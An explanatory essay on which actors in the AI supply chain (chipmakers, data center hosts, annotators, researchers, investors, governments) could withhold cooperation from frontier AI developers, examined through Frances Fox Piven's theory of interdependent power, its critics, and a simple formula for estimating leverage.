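# Interdependent power and which actors could withhold cooperation from AI development

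## What AI development needs from other people and institutions

Interdependent power is the sociologist Frances Fox Piven's term for the ability to sway others by withdrawing, or threatening to withdraw, cooperation they depend on. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) depends on many people it does not control, any of whom could in principle refuse to cooperate. If the technicians in a chip factory stopped work, the factory would ship fewer processors. If a county board denied a building permit, no data center could be built on that site. A developer whose researchers resigned would have to postpone its next model or find others to build it, and one whose customers left would have less money to pay for a new model.

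The companies most concerned are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and training is the process of setting them. For a language model, software feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Each calculation is simple, but there are so many that a training run occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The company then needs more chips to run the finished model for its users. In the field, "compute" means the computing capacity needed for both training and running models.

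### Making the chips

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, estimates that Nvidia's chips alone supply over 60%. Chip design, the first step, needs these companies' engineers and their willingness to sell. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms to manufacture them.

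A factory builds a chip's circuits one layer at a time on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, the factory deposits a material, coats it with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film with light (lithography), and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. The whole process involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, a Dutch company that makes many of the lithography machines. Older machines still print most of a chip's layers, but the finest layers on the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines.

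ASML in turn relies on more than 44,000 employees and about 5,100 suppliers, including the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, which helps develop the machines' optics. Chipmakers still need ASML after delivery because it upgrades the machines in their factories and supplies the software that keeps the machines in adjustment. In October 2026 the company warned that its planned output would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up*, 2026).

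The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, Stanford HAI found. Its share of all contract chipmaking, which includes chips for phones and cars, depends on the definition of the market. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung next at 5.9%. The market-research firm IDC (2026), which uses a wider definition that includes companies making chips of their own design, expected 44% for the year. For AI development, TSMC's share of leading AI chips matters more. Making those chips requires the cooperation of the engineers and technicians who keep TSMC's production lines running.

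A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). These shares can change quickly; a year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%.

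Joining the processor to its memory is a separate step, called advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, the two sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon full of fine wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in AI chip supply in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC has since expanded its capacity. IDC reported that by March 2026 the company had raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI calculated that four companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging supply in 2025, and a similar share of high-bandwidth memory by value.

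### Housing and powering them

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that holds computers and the equipment to power and cool them. To build one, a company needs a landowner willing to sell or lease it land, a local government to approve the project, and electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers. People who live nearby can also influence the project through hearings, elections and lawsuits. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That count includes far more than the few very large campuses where frontier developers train their models.

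AI development also needs electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, could use data centers with 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Worldwide, AI compute draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the demand of New York state. Chips use only about half of a site's power, and the rest goes to servers, networks and cooling. Utilities call a single customer of this size a large load. Before connecting one, the utility has to study the request and often build new lines or substations, and regulators may have to approve the terms. Many data centers also use water for cooling, so their operators have to deal with the local water authority.

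Companies often use data centers owned by other companies. Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, but Epoch AI lists its user as Anthropic, a rival developer that makes the Claude models. So a dispute between a town and a data center's owner can also affect the company that uses the site.

### Data, human feedback and research

Training an AI model requires data as well as chips and electricity. Language models learn first from enormous collections of text, code and images. Most of this material was made by people who were not thinking of AI at the time, including journalists, novelists, programmers, illustrators and people who answered strangers' questions on web forums. Some publishers sell licenses to their archives, and others block the programs that collect web pages.

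After this stage, a model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Developers improve it partly with human feedback. In the most common method, people compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Other workers write example answers, label images or check solutions in their own specialty. People who do this work are called data annotators, and few of them work directly for the developer whose model they help train. An article in IPS Journal, a magazine of politics and society, describes AI as the product of chains of engineers, contractors, cloud workers, annotators, content moderators and vendors across many firms, and notes that American labor law requires an employer to bargain only with its own employees.

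Researchers and engineers at the frontier developers decide how to train the model. They choose the methods, run smaller experiments to see which ideas hold up, keep the main training run going when hardware fails, and test the result. Few companies employ them. Epoch AI names five developers as probably the best supplied with compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. According to IPS Journal, only 1.3% of workers in the American professional and technical sector belong to a union, so when these employees act together, they mostly do so without one.

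### Money, customers and permission

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Some cloud companies also compete with the AI developers they supply. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and trains its own models.

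Epoch AI reported that spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of the world's economic output, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year. In June 2026, the capital spending of the five big owners was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to draw on its savings or raise outside money, which lenders and shareholders can refuse to provide.

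AI developers also need customers. The revenue customers provide, along with the investment it attracts, lets a developer rent more chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at the current pace) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion between January and the end of March 2026. The customers include individual subscribers, businesses that build a model into their own products, and government departments.

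AI developers also need permission from governments. A national government can license or forbid the export of chips and the machines that make them. States and provinces regulate utilities, and counties and towns control land use. Legislatures can set conditions on training or selling a model. No single office approves AI development as such, and a project with one government's consent may still need another's.

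### Forms of refusal

Refusal here means openly withholding something one would otherwise supply, without damaging anything, so it excludes sabotage. Its form depends mostly on the relationship. Employees can strike, stopping work together to win a demand and expecting to return once they have it. They can also resign, or stay in the job and turn down a particular project. Buyers can boycott a company by agreeing among themselves not to buy from it, usually until it changes some practice. Firms can decline a contract. A public authority can deny a permit for one project or declare a moratorium, a temporary official stop on approving or building a whole class of projects.

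| Step | Whose cooperation it needs | Forms that refusal could take |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers at the design companies; the companies as sellers | Strike, resignation, declining an order |
| Lithography machines | ASML's staff and suppliers; governments that license exports | Strike, withholding parts or service, denying an export license |
| Fabrication, memory and packaging | Technicians and engineers at TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Strike, refusing overtime |
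| Land and construction | Landowners, residents, local officials, building workers | Declining to sell, denying a permit, moratorium, strike |
| Electricity and water | Utilities, their regulators, water authorities | Declining or delaying a connection, setting terms that the customer won't accept |
| Training data and human feedback | Writers, artists, publishers, annotators | Withholding a license, blocking data collection, strike |
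| Research and engineering | Staff of the frontier developers | Strike, resignation, turning down a project |
| Capital and cloud capacity | Investors, lenders, cloud companies | Declining to invest, lend or rent |
| Sales | Individuals, businesses, government departments | Boycott, canceling a contract |
| Legal permission | National, state and local governments | Denying a license, moratorium, prohibition |

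In many of these cases, a threat may be enough. A developer that expects a strike or a lost contract can give way before anyone withholds anything, so such episodes are harder to find in the record than open disputes.

### Refusing AI and refusing one use of it

Some people refuse to work on AI at all, but most recorded refusals are narrower. They concern one use, customer or site, such as AI work for the military, and the people involved are often content for other AI development to continue.

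IPS Journal describes two campaigns by Google employees against Pentagon work. In 2018 employees organized against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to analyze drone footage, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. In a later letter, more than 600 employees asked the chief executive to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They were worried about particular uses, including lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but argued that only a complete refusal could guarantee that Google would not be involved in such harms. Google could have met even this broad demand in full and still trained its next model on schedule.

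The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large technology companies, takes nearly the opposite approach to the Google employees, who asked their company to give up a set of contracts. Its report *Artificial Power* argues that the central issue is the power of the companies behind AI, not whether one system or application is good or bad, and calls for "rejecting the current industry trajectory around large scale AI". The report does not reject all AI, and holds that a different kind is possible. But a campaign that took up its argument would be asking frontier developers to give up their main business.

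A canceled military contract shows that employees could make one customer's business not worth keeping, but it isn't evidence that they could halt the training of frontier models. The same caution applies when a town turns away a data center over its water supply or electricity bills, because the residents may have no opinion about AI and the company may build in the next county.

Withholding cooperation to slow frontier developers can also affect many others, because the early steps of the supply chain serve many users at once. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, to models that anyone can download and run, and to work such as biology, robotics and ranking social media feeds. TSMC's factories also make the chips for new iPhones, which helped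 its sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. A researcher can decline to work on one model, but a stoppage at a chip factory would be much harder to target and would affect phone buyers and hospital software along with frontier developers.

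## Piven's theory of interdependent power and its critics

Piven developed the theory over about four decades, much of it with Richard Cloward of Columbia University. It began as a question about protest in the early 1960s, when poor Black and Puerto Rican residents of American cities marched, yelled and threw garbage on the lawns of city halls. Liberal sympathizers told them to vote and petition instead. In *The Power of Disruption*, a 2015 interview with the political scientist Lorraine Minnite, Piven says many of the protesters had already tried the normal procedures and officials had ignored them. She concluded that people turned to disorder because it was the tactic that might work.

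Piven and Cloward made "disruption" the central term of *Poor People's Movements* (1977). According to Fuller's summary of the book in *What Works?* (2005), they argued that the industrial workers' movement of the 1930s and the civil rights movement of the 1960s won by withholding what their members normally contributed to institutions, such as work, rent or obedience to the law. They also credited most of the gains to disruption rather than mass organization, a claim that Gross (2020) describes as controversial well beyond the organizations they studied. In *Rulemaking, Rulebreaking, and Power* (2005), Piven and Cloward added that dominant groups make rules partly to keep other groups from using the leverage they have, so breaking a rule can be a way for those groups to use it.

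Other scholars of protest often used "disruption" to mean noise, disorder or violence. In *Challenging Authority* (2006), Piven defined it more narrowly as the withdrawal of cooperation on which others depend. A silent strike can therefore be disruptive, while a loud march may leave every institution running as before. Picket lines, for example, once physically kept replacement workers out of plants. American courts limited the number of pickets and required them to keep moving, so strikers could still inform the public but lost much of their power to stop production. In her 2007 presidential address to the American Sociological Association, published in the *American Sociological Review* (2008), Piven preferred the term "interdependent power" because it points to the social relations that the power comes from.

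### How the argument runs

Piven starts from a definition of power in the tradition of the sociologist Max Weber, as the ability to influence what others do even when they resist. Most theorists explain this ability by power resources such as money, office, weapons and prestige, which an actor owns or controls and can use to coerce or induce others. People near the top of a society hold most of these resources and can use one kind to get more of another, so on this view they should win nearly every contest.

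In the address, Piven agrees that they usually do, but she lists exceptions. Rioting crowds in late medieval cities forced the creation of early systems of poor relief. Striking workers forced industrial countries to adopt labor protections. In Argentina, unemployed workers who blocked roads won what she describes as the first unemployment subsidies in Latin American history. None of these groups had many power resources, so she looks for another source of power.

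Piven argues that this power comes from cooperation. Producing goods, raising children and governing a country all take contributions from many people, and anyone who contributes has potential power over those who depend on them, because they could stop. Employers control jobs and investment but need workers to staff the assembly line, and landlords own the fields but need tenants to till them. In the interview with Minnite, Piven gives the example of nannies and maids in New York or London. If they stayed home, some of the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them couldn't go to work either.

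Dependence is mutual, so the powerful can use it too. An investor who pulls money out of a country is withdrawing cooperation, just as a striker is. Piven also treats the two best-known theories of popular power as special cases of interdependent power. In democratic theory officials depend on voters, and in Marx and Engels's theory factory owners depend on workers. The two kinds of dependence affect each other, since officials who fear the voters are less willing to send troops against a strike.

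Piven claims only that nannies and tenants could be powerful under certain conditions, not that they already are. Most of the time, their position gives them latent leverage that they have not used.

### Why people seldom use it

The most basic obstacle is that institutions forbid people to withdraw their cooperation. In fourteenth-century England, the Statute of Laborers bound workers to their employers, and later laws banned unions and strikes. In the United States, union contracts and public-sector laws still prohibit many strikes. Some rules are compromises. A law that sets the conditions for a legal strike, for example, restricts strikers but also gives them some protection. Still, because rules reflect the inequalities of the society that made them, Piven thinks people often have to defy them before they can use their leverage.

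People also have to recognize that others depend on them. Prevailing ideas give more weight to a husband's wages than to his wife's housework, and more to an entrepreneur's capital than to workers' labor. The labor movements of Europe and North America grew out of a workers' culture, expressed partly in songs, in which labor counted for more than capital.

Even workers who know their importance gain little by stopping work one at a time, so they have to coordinate. Owners have an advantage here because a single company can close a plant without organizing anyone. Mines and factories used to make coordination easier by putting people with the same grievances in one place. As those workforces shrank in the older industrial countries, unions tried to coordinate across borders. In 2007, for example, two labor organizations announced an alliance of Boeing workers in seven countries. Piven judged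 that much of this effort amounted to proclamations and wishful thinking, though she thought some alliances were more solid.

Those who refuse must survive the interruption, because they depend on the relationship as well. Strikers still have to buy food and pay rent, and boycotters have to do without whatever they are boycotting. The other side may retaliate or leave for good. *Challenging Authority* treats this threat of exit as a separate obstacle, because an employer may replace the strikers or move the plant to Mexico. Piven notes that some managers only threaten to move, but a good many do.

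Ties to family, church or party can also discourage people from withholding cooperation. In the early nineteenth century, English Methodist preachers warned their parishioners that the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery, would suffer in hell. But the same ties can help people resist, as when churches supported the Solidarity movement in Poland and the civil rights movement in the United States.

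A group that has solved all these problems once may keep using the same solution after conditions change. Piven compares strategies to scripts. People remember them because they once worked, and organizations that grew out of old victories keep repeating them. Dominant groups usually adapt faster because they have better information and more experts. When English textile manufacturers replaced hand looms with machines, they still needed workers, but they hired women and children for the mills and abandoned the hand-loom weavers, whose methods of resistance belonged to the older system. The civil rights movement did change its methods. According to research that Fuller reviews, opponents had learned to neutralize bus boycotts through the courts and harassment, and the movement stalled until activists began sit-ins in 1960.

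### Hegel and Gene Sharp

Piven traces the idea that people at the top depend on those below them back to G. W. F. Hegel. In his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), two people fight for recognition and one submits to save his life. The master then lives off the servant's work, but the servant's recognition is worth little to him because he doesn't regard the servant as an equal. The servant sees his own skill in the things he makes and begins to think of himself as independent, but he doesn't withhold his work. In Piven's terms, he has overcome one obstacle, not recognizing his own contribution, and still faces the others.

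The American political scientist Gene Sharp came closer to Piven's view in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers have no power of their own because they depend on soldiers, clerks, taxpayers and ordinary subjects to obey, and that a government collapses if enough of them stop. Sharp wrote mainly about governments, while Piven applies the same reasoning to employers, landlords and families. He also recommended nonviolence as the most effective method, whereas Piven regards both violence and nonviolence as strategic choices that may or may not accompany a withdrawal of cooperation.

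Sharp's critics, including the Australian social scientist Brian Martin, objected that he divided society into rulers and subjects who choose to obey, and so neglected structures such as capitalism, bureaucracy and patriarchy, which leave many people little choice. Piven's list of obstacles partly answers this objection. A second objection, which applies to both Sharp and Piven, is that a ruler may not need the particular people he oppresses. For example, a government that lives on oil revenue and recruits its army from one region can survive when people in another region refuse to cooperate.

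Dependence on consent also does not show that nonviolence is the best way to withdraw it, but the evidence has favored Sharp on this point. In *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, Chenoweth notes that communist guerrillas in the Philippines spread to every region but never took power, while a reformist opposition that united in 1985 helped to drive out President Ferdinand Marcos the next year. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) concluded that nonviolent campaigns succeed despite armed groups fighting alongside them, and seldom because of them. The advantage of nonviolence has narrowed, however. Holmberg compared conflicts from 1945 to 1999 with those from 2000 to 2013 and found that nonviolent campaigns had become less successful as fewer people took part. This research concerns national political conflicts, so it offers only indirect guidance about refusals aimed at a company.

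### Specialization and global supply chains

Piven argues that globalization puts more people in a position to interrupt production, because as work becomes more specialized, each product needs contributions from more people in more places. Many other writers hold that globalization has weakened workers, because a company can now move production to wherever labor is cheapest. Piven grants that capital can leave "with the click of a mouse", but a company that outsources only exchanges its dependence on workers at home for dependence on workers abroad and on the ships, trucks and networks that connect them. Companies that keep little stock and rely on just-in-time delivery feel an interruption sooner. In his review of *Challenging Authority* for *Logos*, the sociologist Fred Block highlights her example that a fairly small number of dockworkers, truck drivers and warehouse employees could stop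 Wal-Mart's supply lines.

The address includes several cases from the years just before it. Highland protesters in Bolivia blocked the roads to La Paz, and successive governments fell. Farmers south of Calcutta refused to sell their land for a petrochemical plant; fourteen of them were shot dead, and the authorities shelved the plan, at least for a time. When copper miners in Peru struck in May 2007, the price of copper in New York reached an eleven-month high. In the Niger Delta, militants took oil workers hostage and blew up oil and gas facilities, which cut production and raised the world price of oil.

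These cases show that a local dispute can have effects far away, but they don't establish that power from below has grown. Piven chose disputes that had made international news, and she gives no count of those that went unnoticed. A price rise isn't a concession to the miners, and the headline of the news report she cites attributes the rise to American economic data as well as the strike. The Indian farmers withheld their land and the Peruvian miners their labor, but the Nigerian militants attacked an industry, so their success isn't evidence of what withholding cooperation can achieve.

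Specialization can also make a refusal easier to get around. If a product needs a hundred parts and ten firms make each part, no single firm can stop production for long. Specialization increases leverage only if the specialist is hard to replace. In AI development, ASML's EUV machines have no substitute, but one data center site can often replace another.

One of Piven's own footnotes illustrates the difficulty. In the 1990s most Western oil companies left Sudan after pressure from human rights groups and harassment by local rebels, and Chinese, Malaysian and Indian companies took their place. This is displacement, in which refused work moves to another firm, place or country, so the target loses but the field as a whole doesn't slow. Piven mentions the newcomers to reassure protesters that they need not lose much when investors leave, because others will bid. But such replacements would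 work against campaigners who wanted the oil to stay in the ground.

### What the statistics show

The sociologist William Gamson carried out the first systematic test of what makes protest succeed. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he sampled 53 American groups that challenged an authority between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman and whether the people it represented gained new advantages. By Fuller's account, 49% of the groups won most or all of the advantages they sought.

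*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews the results and the long argument that followed. Groups that used violence or other radical tactics succeeded more often, while groups that suffered violence did worse. Groups also succeeded more often when they had a single issue, a centralized and bureaucratic structure, and no internal factions. The finding on radical tactics supports Piven and Cloward, at least loosely, but the emphasis on structure does not.

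Gamson compared two factors at a time, so he could not tell whether a tactic mattered in itself or merely went along with something else. His sample was small, and trade unions made up a large part of it. But he published all his data, and others reanalyzed them:

- Steedly and Foley (1979) used methods that weigh several factors together. Groups did best if they didn't seek to replace their opponents. Alliances, unity and limited goals came next, and willingness to use sanctions against the opponent came last among the factors that mattered.
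- Mirowsky and Ross (1981) found that what a group controlled, above all its beliefs and goals, counted for more than outside support or the situation.
- Goldstone (1980) found that neither organization nor tactics had any effect. In his model, groups won when a broad national crisis came along.
- Frey and colleagues (1992), who ran the analysis on three versions of the sample, again found that unity and not trying to replace the opponent helped. They wanted future models to include both strategy and outside constraints.

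Goldstone's result is the most damaging to the idea that disruption wins concessions, but it fits part of Piven's historical account. Piven writes that the crowds of the American Revolution were powerful because conflict between the colonial elites and Britain had already weakened the state. A crisis might create the opportunity for concessions while refusal to cooperate still matters. The data can't settle this, with only 53 cases spread over 145 years.

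Studies differ on whether violence helps strikers. Taft and Ross (1969) found that it nearly always hurt American unions, and Snyder and Kelly (1976) found that violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 were less successful than peaceful ones. Shorter and Tilly (1971) found the opposite in France. Because both violent and peaceful strikers had stopped work, these comparisons do not show how much the stoppage itself achieved.

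A later study of homeless people's organizations by Cress and Snow (2000), which Fuller describes, found that some successful groups used disruption and had allies on the city council. Others avoided disruption and worked in cities that already had a homelessness agency. Where a group had both council allies and such an agency, its tactics made no difference. Fuller concludes that disruption helps mainly when milder methods have failed, and that it can alienate allies when officials are already sympathetic. None of this research measured how much the target depended on the protesters, which is central to Piven's theory.

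### Objections and replies

If everyone has potential power, the theory can seem to fit any outcome, because a successful strike shows that the workers had leverage and a failed one shows that some obstacle remained. Massad (1980), in *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, made a related complaint about *Poor People's Movements*. Piven and Cloward's only explanation for why Congress passed the Wagner Act, which protected unions, in 1935 and not earlier was that the timing was now right and that labor agitation had helped to make it so. Massad added that in an earlier book they had seemed to attribute federal relief to competition between the parties instead of protest. A defender can answer that observers can look for obstacles before the outcome is known, for example by asking how long strikers could go unpaid or whether replacements are available. That would make the theory testable, but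 Piven mostly uses it to interpret history.

Critics also say Piven underrates organization. Besides Gamson's finding, Giugni cites a study of late nineteenth-century Massachusetts in which union-sponsored strikes lasted longer and succeeded more often. Piven and Cloward reply that a riot needs little more than numbers, closeness and some communication. Piven adds that French unions have lost members, much as American ones have, but keep considerable power because they can still bring out large crowds. The reply is convincing for a day of protest, but much less so for a refusal that has to last for months, when someone must collect a strike fund and keep people from drifting back to work.

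A harder problem is predicting whether disruption will bring concessions or repression. *Challenging Authority* contains an example of each. In 1894, workers at the Pullman railroad-car company struck over wage cuts, and the American Railway Union refused to handle trains with Pullman cars. The railroads depended heavily on these workers, but the owners accused them of interfering with the mail, and the federal government used an injunction and troops to break the strike and destroy the union. In 1936, by contrast, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor told steelworkers that they could count on public relief funds if they struck, and the governor promised never to use state troops against a strike.

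Piven explains concessions through electoral politics. Politicians hold together coalitions of voters by avoiding divisive issues, and a movement forces such an issue into the open. Politicians make concessions when repression would lose them voters they need. Block finds this persuasive as history but notes that she doesn't explain when port workers could use their power without severe repression, or how a movement can make sure that elites are divided. According to Massad, the state's response depends on the balance of interests for and against the protesters. If he is right, disruption explains why officials had to respond, but other facts explain how they responded. Cress and Snow's finding about allies on the city council is consistent with this view.

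The importance of a job is also easily confused with the importance of the person doing it. A family can usually replace its nanny, even though a city could not replace all its nannies in a week. Piven accepts that some relationships matter far more than others, and she insists that leverage belongs to particular groups facing particular employers at particular times, not to labor in general. Her theory therefore avoids this mistake, but her general argument can't identify who has leverage without separate measures of dependence.

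Finally, people can have leverage whether or not their cause is right. Piven writes that interdependent power has always had a "dark side", and her examples include suicide bombers and the violence of the Western Federation of Miners. In 2022 an interviewer for Democracy Now! pointed out that the far right can use refusal too. Piven called the growth of fascism extremely dangerous and put her hopes in activists and educators, but she offered no test for telling a good refusal from a bad one.

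A small group at a critical point may be able to veto something that most people want. Residents of the Argentine town of Gualeguaychú blocked an international bridge to stop a paper mill in Uruguay, which they feared would pollute a shared river. According to Piven, their protest threatened the whole Uruguayan economy. A partial reply from her theory is that investors and employers already have such a veto and seldom need to organize to use it. That is a reason not to single out the townspeople for blame, but it doesn't settle whether Uruguay should have had the mill, which depends on jobs, pollution and who should decide about a shared river.

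## How to estimate an actor's leverage

Leverage is easier to compare across groups once dependence has a definition. The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), argued that it makes no sense to call someone powerful without specifying over whom, because the same person can dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He treated power as a property of the relation between two actors, A and B. A depends on B more when A cares more about what B provides, and less when A can easily get it elsewhere, counting the cost of switching. Emerson then set the two quantities equal:

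power of B over A = dependence of A on B

B usually depends on A as well, so B's advantage is how much more A depends on B than B depends on A. When they depend on each other heavily and equally, neither side dominates, but each can still get a great deal out of the other. A frontier developer and the cloud company that houses its chips may be in this position.

Emerson's definition implies four ways for the weaker side to reduce its disadvantage. It can care less about what the stronger side provides, find another source of it, get the stronger side to value its contribution more, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives. Cutting off alternatives usually takes a coalition. For example, a developer can replace one data annotator with another, but not if both have agreed to refuse the work.

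### Sources of workers' power

Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguished workers' structural power, which comes from their place in the economy, from their associational power, which comes from organizing. Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, divided structural power into marketplace and workplace bargaining power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they have another way to earn a living. They have workplace bargaining power when they can stop a larger process by stopping their own work.

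A change in production can move workers' marketplace power and their power to disrupt production in opposite directions. The assembly line made many craft skills unnecessary, so employers could hire people with no industrial experience, but it also let a few workers halt a whole plant. In AI development, a researcher with rare skills may have marketplace power even if a month's absence delays nothing, while a technician with more common skills may be able to hold up a factory's shipments.

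The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure the power workers get from their position in the economy. According to Moody (2023), in *In Search of Worker Strategy*, he used Italy's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how far a strike in one industry would disrupt the rest. Electricity workers would score high on this measure because nearly every industry buys electricity. But the tables record the value of purchases, so the measure can understate the leverage of workers who make a cheap part that has no substitute and can hold up an expensive product. It also gives everyone in an industry the same score. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses this second problem by combining American input-output tables with data on which occupations each industry employs.

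Later researchers added institutional and societal power to the kinds Wright and Silver had described, and *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) presents them together. Institutional power comes from legal rights and recognized procedures, which can outlast the strength that won them but also restrict what a union may do. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes more institutional power for British workers, including seats on company boards and a duty on employers to disclose their use of AI. Societal power comes from allies and from public belief that a cause is just.

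### A formula for harm

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a refusal would hurt its target:

H = (T − B) × L × s

- H is the harm to the target, in money.
- T is the number of days the refusal lasts.
- B is the buffer, the number of days the target can carry on as before by using stock, spare capacity or slack in its schedule.
- L is the target's daily loss once the buffer has run out, if nobody replaces the missing contribution.
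- s is the share of the contribution that the target can't replace, from 0 (all of it is replaceable) to 1 (none is).

If the refusal ends before the buffer runs out, H is zero. L corresponds to the first part of Emerson's definition, how much the target values the contribution, and s to the second, how easily the target can get it elsewhere.

The refusers lose something too, and they can hold out only for so long. A group that can't hold out until the buffer runs out can do no harm by this measure, however important its work is. The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula.

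| | Chip-plant crew | Pool of annotators | Town refusing a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of refusal (T) | 20 days | 20 days | 365 days |
| Buffer (B) | 5 days | 10 days | 65 days |
| Daily loss (L) | $50 million | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Share the target can't replace (s) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Harm to the target (H) | $450 million | $500,000 | $75 million |
| Refusers' own loss | $20 million | $1 million | $10 million |

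The chip company has five days of finished chips in storage, and managers and non-strikers can keep 40% of production going. A 20-day strike therefore costs the company 15 days × $50 million a day × 0.6, or $450 million. If the 5,000 strikers each give up $200 a day, they lose $20 million in total, less than a twentieth of the company's loss.

The 1,000 annotators each give up $50 a day. Their client has ten days of labeled data in reserve and can send 90% of the work to other contractors, so the annotators lose twice as much as the client. If the annotators had to go back to work after ten days to pay their rent, the client would lose nothing, because its reserve would have lasted until then.

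The town's refusal doesn't hurt the data center company for the first 65 days, because the company would have spent them waiting for a grid study anyway. After that, the company can put three-quarters of the planned capacity at other sites. The town gives up $10 million in tax revenue over the year, but its residents keep their wages, so they can hold out much longer than strikers.

Small changes in the inputs can change the estimate a lot. If the chip company increased its stock from five days' supply to fifteen, the harm would fall from $450 million to $150 million. Governments and employers have prepared for strikes by stockpiling. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who had Britain's Coal Board store a year's worth of coal before she took on the miners' union.

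Real losses also vary from day to day. A factory may make up some lost output later through overtime, while a customer who waits two weeks may then leave for good. The share that the target can't replace usually shrinks as it finds substitutes, and in the town's case it would fall to zero once the company had enough land elsewhere. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for predicting the losses from a particular refusal.

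### Why a threat can be enough

Because a stoppage costs both sides money, both can gain by settling before it starts. Suppose the chip company and its crew both expect the 20-day strike to end in a raise worth $100 million. The strike would then cost the company $550 million in all and leave the crew $80 million better off. Both would do better by agreeing at once on any raise worth between $80 million and $550 million. In the economist John Hicks's model, as Pantsios and Polachek (2017) explain it, the two sides can agree on a wage without a strike if each knows how much the other would concede to avoid a longer one.

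The terms the parties settle on depend partly on who loses less by waiting. In Muthoo's account, a large strike fund strengthens a union and a large stock of finished goods strengthens the firm. A threat must also be credible. An employee who earns £65,001 gains nothing by threatening to leave for a job that pays £65,000, because the employer knows that the employee would be worse off.

Negotiators can make a threat more credible by arranging to lose something if they back down. Muthoo quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which union leaders persuade their members that management can pay $2. The leaders might then lose their positions if they accepted $1.60, and management knows this. But if both sides commit themselves to incompatible demands in this way, they may cause a strike that neither wanted.

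*Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) reviews other reasons why settlements fail. A union may not know how profitable a company is. A strike can help it find out, because a more profitable company loses more each day and tends to give in sooner. Either side may be too optimistic about winning. A union may also accept losses now to earn a reputation for toughness in later negotiations.

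If strong groups often win without striking, counting strikes will understate their leverage. Perrone found that workers in disruptive positions had somewhat higher wages but were hardly more likely to strike, and Moody suggests that the threat of a strike may have been enough. *Strikes and Wages* examined a large sample of union contracts and found no systematic relation between wages and strike outcomes. It did find that negotiated wages were lower where regional unemployment was higher, which fits the idea of marketplace bargaining power. Actual strikes may still raise incomes, however. In *Struggles pay off*, Angelone and Canale (2026) found that strikes in Western Europe were associated with higher incomes for workers, even after accounting for unemployment, inflation and union membership.

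### Solidarity, law and politics

Two groups with identical figures in the table could have very different chances of winning. Dockworkers can interrupt trade almost anywhere, but Fox-Hodess (2023), in *No Magic Bullet*, found that their unions tend to be weak in countries where other unions are weak. In Colombia, the privatization of the ports in the early 1990s destroyed the dockworkers' national union overnight, and three decades later they were still struggling for union recognition. The ports still needed their labor, but the workers had little means of withholding it collectively.

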